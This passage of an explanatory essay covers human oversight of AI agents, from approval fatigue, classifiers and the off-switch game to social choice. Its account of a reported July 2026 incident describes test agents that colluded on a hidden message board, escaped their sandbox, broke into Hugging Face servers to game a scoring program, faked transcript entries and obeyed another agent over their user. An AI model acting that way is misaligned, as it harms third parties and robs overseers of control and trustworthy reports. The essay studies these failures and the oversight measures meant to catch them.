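Pilots show part of this pattern. According to Margondai and colleagues, automation leaves pilots' ability to handle the controls largely intact, but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. The evidence from medicine is less clear. In one study, experienced doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4 per cent of those they performed without it afterwards. But the study included only 19 doctors, and the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find.

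People can also fail while paying attention, through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite good evidence against it. In a 2023 study, radiologists read breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI. They were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, and between 20 and 45 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Better machines can make the problem worse. In a 2022 experiment, recruiters with a high-quality AI read job applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

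### Approving every step

By default, Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software, used to ask its user to approve each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve after many requests. Users approved 93 per cent of requests in early figures, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, and 97 per cent by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

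If 97 commands in 100 are safe, a careful user will approve 97 in 100, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. To find out whether users notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a special test environment. At some point in each session, the text of one request changed to show a plainly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. A classifier, a program that decides whether to allow or block each command, stopped 89 per cent of the same commands.

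| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

If either the people or the classifier could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6 per cent. The classifier alone would have stopped 937, so the people would have added six, and they would have had to interrupt their work for every request.

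Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it was announcing that the classifier would replace the requests by default. The testers were not protecting their own files, which may have made them less careful, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also does not report how often the people and the classifier blocked safe commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Despite these doubts, the gap is too large to believe that a typical user checks each step.

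Outside the test, users had already taken themselves out of the loop in a quarter of interactive sessions, which began with permission checks switched off. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged between May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

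Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a central weakness in their responses to a United States government consultation on the security of agents. Microsoft argued in its response that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

Experienced users seem to supervise differently, not necessarily less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on an Anthropic study from February 2026, says that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. Blockchain News adds that this share passes 40 per cent by a user's 750th session, while the share of turns in which users interrupt the program rises from about 5 to 9 per cent. These users have moved from being in the loop to something closer to oversight. An interruption also suggests that the user was watching,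 which an approval does not. But neither figure shows how many interruptions prevented harm.

### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that boredom is only part of the problem, because "oversight degrades the overseer." To supervise an agent reliably, a person must know the task, understand what the agent is doing, and be sceptical enough to question a fluent explanation. The paper argues that long use of AI weakens all three abilities. The user also has to pursue a goal while guarding against the agent's mistakes, and the agent produces plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can read them.

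Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread from the user to the machine. Companies train models partly on what users approve. If tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, training will reward such plans, which make the next user less careful. This loop could arise without anyone intending harm, as long as the company treats approval as a sign of good work. They present it as a possibility and do not report observing it from start to finish.

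The evidence is stronger for a loss of attention over hours than for a lasting loss of ability. Anthropic's testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, which fits a loss of attention. On lasting ability, Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that measured less connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model. Margondai and colleagues point out that the study had 54 participants, had not passed peer review, and has since drawn published criticism of its methods. They also cite a review of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That review concerned earlier technologies, and healthier people may use more of them. It is not yet known whether generative AI is different.

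Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks permission to act, so the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds. The shift toward interrupting suggests that people do adapt somewhat, but they may not keep pace with agents whose tasks get longer every few months.

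### What control would require

Campaigners against autonomous weapons faced this problem before most software companies did. In 2013 the organisation Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over such weapons, so that no soldier would press a button without understanding what would follow. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that the phrase spread through United Nations discussions but still has no agreed definition.

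The best-known attempt at one comes from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who proposed two conditions in 2018. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people it serves, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions can be traced back to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it. They adapted the conditions from a theory of moral responsibility in which people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

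Neither condition requires a person to approve each step. An autopilot meets both if a competent captain has set it, knows its limits, and can rely on it to turn away when the route she chose becomes dangerous. An agent that asks permission a hundred times a day fails the tracing condition if the person granting permission doesn't understand the requests. It also fails the tracking condition if that person always clicks yes, whatever the reasons for or against. An organisation can therefore increase its control by asking people for fewer decisions, as long as people can make those decisions well.

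For a particular decision, real control comes down to four practical requirements:

- Usable evidence. The person must be able to see what the machine is about to do and what might follow. A log of 10,000 lines is evidence, but few people can use it in a minute.
- Time. The answer must come before the action takes effect, and delay makes any feedback less useful.
- Authority. An employee who loses a bonus for stopping the machine has authority only on paper.
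- Means. There must be a working way to stop the machine, change its instructions or undo what it has done.

Having more of one does not make up for lacking another. An officer with a perfect chart and full authority cannot save a ship whose rudder has jammed. The European Union's AI Act will require that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to interpret, override and stop them. That covers most of this list, but a law cannot guarantee that people will notice when they need to step in. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2022 study of 41 government policies that required human oversight of algorithms, which concluded that people mostly could not do what the policies required and that the policies could make flawed systems look safe.

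### Remedies for weak oversight

One proposal is for people to review an agent's plans instead of its individual actions. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it showed them but only 3 per cent of its requests to act. A plan is short, arrives before the work begins, and raises questions about what the user wants, which people can answer well. But many of those rejections probably reflected preferences, and they do not show that users would notice a dangerous plan. An agent may also depart from its plan, yet Mitchell and colleagues report that even experienced developers rely on the plan to tell them what the agent will do. Reviewing plans therefore helps people set the aim, but something else has to check that the agent keeps to it.

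Another option is to let routine actions through and flag those that are irreversible or unusually risky. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, along with a limit on each reviewer's workload. If the queue exceeds that limit, the organisation should slow or pause the agents or add reviewers. This would treat reviewers' attention as scarce. Project Cybersyn followed the same reasoning when it kept most disturbances away from the ministry.

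The success of having people review only flagged actions depends on the program that flags them. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the program flags 89 per cent of dangerous actions and 1 per cent of safe ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it would flag 89 dangerous ones and 999 safe ones. Reviewers would see only about 1 per cent of the actions, but more than nine in ten flags would still be false alarms, so the habit of approving could return. The other 11 dangerous actions would go through without review. Some harm also comes from many small steps, none of which looks irreversible alone.

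Organisations could also rotate reviewers and enforce breaks. This should reduce fatigue, but the test with dangerous commands suggests it would achieve little by itself, because testers missed about five in six even early in a session, when they were fresh. A reviewer who takes over halfway through a long task also has to work out what the agent has done so far. Rotation is more useful for preserving skill, if people spend some of their time doing the work without AI. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest reserving a share of decisions for people, to keep them engaged and in practice, though a firm under pressure to cut costs may see this as waste.

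Machines might help people check machines. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested simple versions of this idea with a 2023 version of GPT-4. In the first study, 192 people answered difficult questions that had two possible answers. They could talk to the model, which they knew was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments helped when the model was wrong, but made no overall difference. In the second, people searched the web to check the model's answers, and half of them had the model's guidance on how to do it. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even in the wrong ones.

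Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either alone. They found that part of the success probably came from people who happened to have knowledge the model lacked. That advantage will disappear as models gain more knowledge. Formal debates between two models have produced better results. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which debates raised the accuracy of weaker judges from 60 to 88 per cent. The debaters had access to information that the judges lacked, and the gains were small or absent in other settings. All these studies used models much weaker than those of 2026. Stronger models could give better explanations of their work, but also more persuasive arguments for their mistakes.

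Anthropic's classifier checks commands itself instead of helping the user check them. It was far better than the testers at blocking dangerous commands, and it did not get tired. But people still have to decide what counts as dangerous and find out whether the classifier applies their decision. The classifier may also share a blind spot with the machine it checks. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to important systems.

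Whatever arrangement an organisation chooses, it can test its reviewers by planting known errors among the real requests and counting how many they find. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, as do Reid and colleagues, and Anthropic did something similar. An organisation whose reviewers found one in seven would know not to rely on them. However, such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and if managers reward high scores, reviewers may learn to look for planted errors and neglect the others. The planted errors will also resemble failures that somebody has already thought of, so they would reveal little about a machine that had learned which steps its reviewers do not inspect.

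## Whether the machine keeps to the aim and accepts correction

People who cannot check a machine's every step need it to keep to their aim unsupervised, or at least to stop when told. Either property can partly make up for the lack of the other. A machine that kept perfectly to the aim would not need correcting, and if a machine always accepted correction, people could start with a slightly wrong aim and fix it later.

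### The steering problem

In the mid-2010s the computer scientist Paul Christiano asked whether anyone would know how to build a useful machine even if all the necessary abilities were already available. In his essay *The steering problem*, on the website Arbital, he imagines a person called Hugh and a set of black boxes that can answer questions, learn from examples and pursue rewards as well as Hugh can. The steering problem is to write a program that uses these boxes and is as useful as Hugh would be if he wanted the project to succeed. The program passes if it could replace Hugh in any project without much extra time, money, labour or harm.

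Christiano gives the example of a machine that has to organise an academic conference. Its designers could write down what makes a conference good, but they would never finish the list. They could have the machine copy successful organisers, but then it could not do better than those organisers. Or they could tell it to maximise attendees' satisfaction, but it would then maximise whatever the designers measured. If they used a short questionnaire, the machine would design the conference to score well on it.

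More computing power would not help people build useful machines, because they cannot state exactly what being useful means. Christiano points out that they can do this for predicting and planning well, so with unlimited computation they could already build machines that do both.

Christiano thinks people can avoid the problem by keeping the decisions for themselves and using machines as assistants, but only while the machines are fairly limited. To illustrate this limit, he asks the reader to imagine a million people overseeing a trillion machines, engineers approving each Google search, or a physics undergraduate supervising a team of world-class physicists.

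He also worries about a machine whose goal is almost right, because it would work against its makers and have a reason to hide the error from them. Some researchers therefore look for designs that do not resist correction even when the goal is wrong. Taylor et al. (2016) similarly divided research on advanced systems into specifying what people value and tolerating mistakes in the specification. They argued that a safety method should not rely on the machine failing to discover some fact, since a more capable machine might discover it. Knowledge alone would not make a machine safe, because under some designs it might know that people were making a mistake and still not care, as Christiano notes in a follow-up essay, Arbital's *The state of the steering problem*.

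### How people could lose control

The argument that people will lose control of capable machines starts from the claim that training does not fix a machine's aim exactly. Developers reward behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to circle, collecting the same targets repeatedly, because targets earned points.

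Critics reply that a machine's aims need not match people's exactly. No employee has exactly the employer's aims, yet most firms survive. Language models have also been trained on a vast amount of text about what people want, so their errors may be small. How much a small error matters depends on how hard the machine pursues its aim and how far its situation differs from its training.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that most aims are easier to achieve for a machine that stays in operation and gains resources. Suppose a machine can either switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or carry on and choose among nine others. If its ranking of the ten outcomes is random, the top-ranked outcome will require it to carry on in 90 per cent of cases. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind in 2021, for machines that always choose the best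 action.

But developers do not pick aims at random, so a fact about most possible aims may not hold for the aims that training produces. The 90 per cent figure also depends on how one counts the outcomes, which was the weakness of measuring steering in bits. Some aims also give a machine little reason to seek power. For example, a machine whose only aim is to finish a translation by Friday gains nothing from running on Saturday.

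The next premise is that a capable machine will act on these incentives. A good planner finds useful means, and passwords, money and copies of itself serve many ends. However, a trained model may be more like a collection of habits than a planner with one steady aim. Many people who could profit from theft also never steal, and developers can train a model to refuse certain means.

The argument's last claim is that people will not be able to reverse what the machine does, because a machine that expects correction can hide its actions or finish before anyone notices. The best reply is that people own the hardware and can turn it off, and that weaker machines will make mistakes first, which gives people time to learn. This reply depends on people noticing the early mistakes and acting on them.

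### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell looked for a way to give a machine an incentive not to disable its off switch. The machine in their model is designed to satisfy a person's preferences but is uncertain what they are. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose a machine estimates a 0.6 chance that its action is worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −10. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the machine defers to a person who always judges correctly, that person will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine therefore does best by letting the person decide whether to switch it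 off.

If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10, or 6 − 10e. Acting is worth 2, so deferring is better only when e is below 0.4. In general, deferring beats acting only if the person's error rate is lower than the probability the machine assigns to its own action being bad.

| Machine's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring beats acting if the person errs in fewer than |
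|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of cases |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% of cases |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% of cases |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never |

In the last row, the machine is certain that the action is good, so it gains nothing by asking a perfect judge and loses by asking an imperfect one.

Careless reviewers weaken the incentive in a different way. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. If a person stopped bad actions at that rate and never stopped a good one, deferring would be worth about 2.5 in the original example, only slightly more than acting without asking.

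The table also shows why Yudkowsky was not satisfied with this approach. As a machine keeps learning about people, it will grow more certain of what they want and have less reason to wait for their decision. People need an off switch most when the machine is confident and wrong. A defender can answer that a machine that has learned correctly does not need the switch, but that answer does not cover this case.

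Ryan Carey showed in 2018 how a programmer's mistake could produce this situation. Suppose the designers forget that an action can do harm, so the machine assigns the action a value of 10 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. The expected value of acting is then 6.8, and because both possible values are positive, the machine's model gives a sensible person no reason to object. The machine will therefore treat an order to stop as the person's error, even if the action's true value is −10.

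Later work changed other assumptions. Tobias Wängberg and colleagues (2017) extended the calculation to any beliefs the machine might hold and any pattern of human error. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Andrew Garber and colleagues let the machine know things that the person does not. Even when the person is perfectly rational, the machine sometimes does best to avoid asking, because the person would decide on worse information. Surprisingly, letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can make the machine defer less often. The philosopher Sven Neth (2025) objects that a machine might not value learning, and that even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. Elliott Thornley, also a philosopher, proposes training machines to have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, a method that does not depend on uncertainty.

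The game describes a machine designed to serve the person but to be uncertain how. Companies don't build the leading language models that way. They reward the models for completing tasks and for giving answers that people or other models rate highly, and hope that the models also learn to defer.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of them broke into another company. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of text as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers at METR and Redwood Research, reports that the test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into in the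 required way.

Agents that were stuck on such tasks found a way to leave each other messages and then a way to reach the internet. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reports in its technical account that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

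The agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours of setting up their message board. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answers. Most of the agents METR studied attacked Hugging Face at least partly to find out how the scoring worked, so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting what they already had.

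The agents understood what OpenAI wanted. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness, and many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. One of them concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined the attack. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

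A few agents refused. One called the others' conduct "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another wanted to email a researcher for access to some data, but first asked the other agents to approve or veto the email. One vetoed it as social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access, and the agent dropped the plan. So training had left these models with some scruples, but those scruples rarely stopped the attack.

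OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its user had not authorised an attack on real servers. A second agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation. In the off-switch game, a machine defers to a person because the person can tell it something about what people want, but this agent deferred to another machine that was trying to cheat on the same test.

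METR's figures are approximate. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found the agents' work often unreliable and could not rule out that the agents had misled them. Still, the main event is not in doubt, because OpenAI and Hugging Face separately found the same stolen credentials.

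### Eight weeks of warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up the technical account as a record of signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The table lists the main ones.

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the later incident did not understand how serious this was |
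| 27 June | An alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents had set up a message board | Staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 5 July | Agents had overloaded a shared service and taken administrator control of it | They took the service offline, rebuilt it, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
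| 19 July | An alarm revealed agents inside OpenAI's own systems | They stopped the tests and, the next day, found the link to Hugging Face |

To control a decision, people need usable evidence, time, authority and means. OpenAI had the means throughout, since the tests stopped when staff stopped them, and somebody there had the authority. On 27 June the responders also had the right evidence but did not realise what it meant. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

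The company also had programs that read its models' written reasoning to look for misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests. It calculates that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

Before dawn on 11 July, an agent first extracted data from a Hugging Face server, and by the afternoon hundreds of agents had joined the attack. OpenAI's alarm came eight days later. Under its new rules, staff who receive the most severe alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants machines to carry out such shutdowns themselves.

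Most of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Nobody knows why, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The agents that set off OpenAI's alarm on 19 July had not taken part in the attack, but had found keys that the attackers left behind. OpenAI therefore did not end the attack or go looking for it.

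### What July adds to the argument

The incident is good evidence that training does not give a model exactly the aim its developers intended. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised messages between agents became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that the training had rewarded the cheating. The company wanted models that solve problems, but its training also strengthened other ways of getting a high score.

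The evidence is mixed on the claim that machines will seek power and protect themselves. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, 66 gave a general interest in passwords or shared computer access as one of their reasons, which fits the prediction that machines will seek resources. But many agents did not try to stay in operation. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help others to cheat, and one described its sacrifice as "rational". Switching such an agent off would achieve little if the others carried on with the same plan.

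The agents also faked entries in their transcripts, and succeeded in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, all in small tests. Their stated purpose was to fool the scoring program, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people. But people rely on the same transcripts to find out what an agent has done, so the agents' ability to fake entries may matter more than their reason for doing it.

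Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening, so nobody could order the agents to stop, and the incident does not show whether they would have obeyed. The agents did find a new way to exchange messages after OpenAI wiped the first board. When Hugging Face cut off their access, one agent considered creating new credentials but waited instead, while another mistook the lost access for a fault in the service.

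People eventually reversed the situation. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down its known uses of that family of research models, though it found one more version on 29 July. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) says the agents had "gone rogue", but notes that they never copied themselves elsewhere. Their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, where the company could turn them off. The incident was therefore not a loss of control, if that means a state people can no longer correct. OpenAI calls it a warning shot and says today's models make such a loss possible.

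Other agents have behaved in similar ways. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. In its own inquiry into the July attack, METR could not run the research model, and the inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

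### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its account of 26 August, OpenAI said it was building training to teach models to keep to their original task and permissions, and to stop safely when a task is broken. More of its grading programs will assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and will reward it for recognising a broken task. OpenAI also now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. It paused some training to do this work, and its largest planned run was still on hold when it published the account.

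Delaying a training run until the safeguards are ready is a correction people can still make easily. Delaying it does not show that the new training works, and in August OpenAI was still running smaller tests to find out how its models behaved. A company also can't rely on withholding a release to prevent harm, because a model can do harm during testing. OpenAI had never planned to sell the model behind most of the July attack.

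### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also doubt that machines will greatly outdo trained forecasters, deny that a machine must be perfectly aligned to avoid disaster. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the loss-of-control argument confuses capability with power. However capable a machine is, what it can change in the world depends on the access and authority people give it. They argue that a machine that badly misunderstood its aims would fail at minor jobs, so nobody would trust it with important ones.

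They also argue that there are many forms of control between approving every step and trusting the machine completely. People can audit its work, monitor it for unusual behaviour, give it only the access a task requires, and install automatic cut-offs. Engineers already use such methods to build safe systems from parts they do not trust. The essay caused a good deal of debate, and Transformer's *What Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would actually do* noted in September 2025 that they had since clarified that by "normal" they did not mean mundane or predictable.

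The July incident supports much of this. Any security engineer would recognise the failures, such as a password shared between many programs, monitoring that nobody had switched on, and an alarm that staff misjudged. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that all companies should rethink how they secure their agents. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. Since the model itself is the same, people can change its behaviour a great deal without first perfecting its aims.

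But the agents got into Hugging Face without permission, by finding weaknesses that neither company knew about. A machine's power therefore depends on what people fail to prevent as well as on what they permit, and the more capable it is, the more they have to prevent. The agents did fail in minor ways first, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. They had been leaving each other messages since May, and people saw this but continued the tests.

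The title of another commentary, the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), recalls the sociologist Charles Perrow. In 1984 he used "normal accident" for a failure in which the parts of a complicated system interact in ways that its operators cannot foresee or follow in time. He thought that such accidents were inevitable in some systems, and that extra safety devices could make them worse by adding more parts.

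OpenAI's answer is to use several independent controls. If three barriers each fail one time in ten, and their failures are unrelated, all three will fail together only one time in a thousand. In July, however, the barrier between agents and the barrier to the outside world failed together because one shared service gave the agents both a place to exchange messages and a route to the internet.

Even a large reduction in risk may not be enough when a company runs many agents at once. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. If its hundredfold improvement had applied evenly to the 700 that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would have remained. With so few partners, they might have achieved nothing, but the message board that brought the 700 together began with a single agent asking for help.

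## Whether people can choose one future together

Even a machine that pursued its aim perfectly would need people to give it that aim. People can use a forecasting model to identify trade-offs, but they may disagree about which to accept. Saying that "we" choose a future therefore assumes some rule for turning many people's preferences into one decision.

### A majority that goes in circles

Suppose a country must choose between fast AI-driven growth, slow change, and strict limits on AI. Three groups of equal size rank these futures as follows.

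| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Fast growth | Slow change | Strict limits |
| Gradualists | Slow change | Strict limits | Fast growth |
| Sceptics | Strict limits | Fast growth | Slow change |

The sceptics put slow change last because they think it would disrupt people's lives for decades without creating enough wealth to compensate them.

Builders and sceptics prefer fast growth to slow change. Builders and gradualists prefer slow change to strict limits, while gradualists and sceptics prefer strict limits to fast growth. So whichever future the country adopts, two-thirds of its people would prefer one particular alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

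If each group were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, only 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6 per cent, would produce a cycle.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered every procedure that turns individual rankings into a ranking for the whole group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that such a procedure might reasonably have to meet:

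1. It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too.
4. There is nobody whose preferences always prevail over everyone else's.
5. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

When there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Better computers can't change this, because the proof covers every possible procedure. The political scientist William Riker concluded in 1982 that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. But the theorem shows only that each procedure fails for some possible set of rankings, and the people of a particular country may never hold those rankings.

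One way round the theorem is therefore to give up the first condition. If the sceptics put fast growth last, all three groups' preferences would fit on a line from fast growth to strict limits, with each group liking a future less the further it lies from its favourite. Slow change would then beat both alternatives. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have preferences of this kind, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the favourite of the voter in the middle wins. There is some evidence that discussion moves people's preferences towards this pattern. But a choice about a whole society also involves equality, safety and who owns the machines, so people's preferences may not fit on one line.

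Another way is to give up the fifth condition and ask people how strongly they feel, for example by having the groups score each future from 0 to 10.

| Group | Fast growth | Slow change | Strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Gradualists | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Sceptics | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 20 | 16 |

Slow change wins if everyone scores honestly. But if the sceptics misstate their views by giving fast growth 10 and slow change 0, fast growth wins by 20 to 18, which is the result they prefer. Arrow also doubted that one person's 10 could mean the same as another's.

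### Who sets the agenda

When majority preferences form a cycle, whoever sets the order of voting can decide the result. Suppose a chair wants fast growth. She first has people vote between slow change and strict limits. Slow change wins, then loses to fast growth. She could have obtained either of the other futures by starting with a different pair.

Voters who look ahead can upset this plan. The gradualists would see that a vote for slow change leads to fast growth, the future they like least, so they would vote for strict limits, which would then win. But the chair can anticipate this and start with a vote between strict limits and fast growth. The sceptics will see that strict limits would later lose to slow change, so they will vote for fast growth, and the chair will get what she wants.

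With more options, voters who look ahead do restrain a chair who has to fix the order of votes in advance. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, proved that she regains her power if she can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. This requires enough rounds of voting, a known final round and, for every policy except her favourite, another that both she and a majority prefer. The last condition almost always holds when the decision covers three or more separate issues, or when she can add payments to win votes.

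The deadline matters because each vote depends on the final outcome people expect. In models where people can reopen the question indefinitely, the chair has much less power. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, also think plausible agendas will usually produce a result near the centre of the range of possible policies. Still, a machine that predicted votes accurately would make it easier for the chair to choose the right order.

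### Agreeing only on what to avoid

People who cannot agree on which future they want might still agree on which to avoid. If the country in the example considered a fourth future, in which a catastrophe killed most of its people, all three groups would rank it last. They could unanimously rule it out and keep the other three open while they continued to argue.

People who agree about a catastrophe may still disagree about how much to give up to prevent it. Suppose strict limits would reduce the chance of the catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but would also halve economic growth. The builders might refuse, and if the country acts only when nearly everyone agrees, their refusal would block any limits.

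The philosopher Allan Gibbard found a similar problem when he relaxed Arrow's second condition so that the group's ties between options no longer had to be consistent with each other. This adds only procedures in which each member of some set of people has a veto. If everyone has a veto, the group in the example is indifferent between all three futures, and the country stays on its current course.

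Keeping options open is not neutral either. Strict limits preserve the chance to decide later, but someone who needs a treatment that faster research would have found may die before then. Keeping options open works best through narrow prohibitions that burden almost no one, so it is better suited to avoiding disasters than to choosing a future.

### What people would want on reflection

Some disagreements come from ignorance. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Following his request would not get him the diamond. Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligent machine should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had matured together for longer, then act on those wishes where they agree.

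The machine would have to predict how each person's wishes would develop, including through conversations with other people. Yudkowsky suggested three measures of how far to trust the result:

- Spread is how unpredictable the person's future wishes are.
- Muddle is how far those wishes contradict each other.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today.

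The machine would weigh how strong and clear people's preferences were as well as how many people held them, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. It would need more agreement to bring about a specific future than to prevent one, and if the predictions became too chaotic, it would stop or call a programmer. Its first job would be to find out what system people would want to replace it with, so its designers would not have to get everything right. Within two days of writing this proposal, Yudkowsky had doubts about starting with the rules on agreement, because they might make a bad first version too hard to replace.

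This might end the cycle in the example. The sceptics rank slow change last because they expect it to create little wealth, and they might move it up if they learned they were wrong. But the builders and the gradualists could agree on every fact and still want different things. Yudkowsky allowed for this by having the machine leave such questions open, so the method settles less when there are many of them.

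A more serious objection is that nobody could check the machine's answer, even if it reported that people would come to want something they now reject. Yudkowsky himself would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's deeper wishes while Fred protested. But he thought machines needed different rules, since a machine that simply obeyed Fred might kill him. He also admitted that the programmers would choose the starting definition of what people want, and that different reasonable definitions might lead to different final answers.

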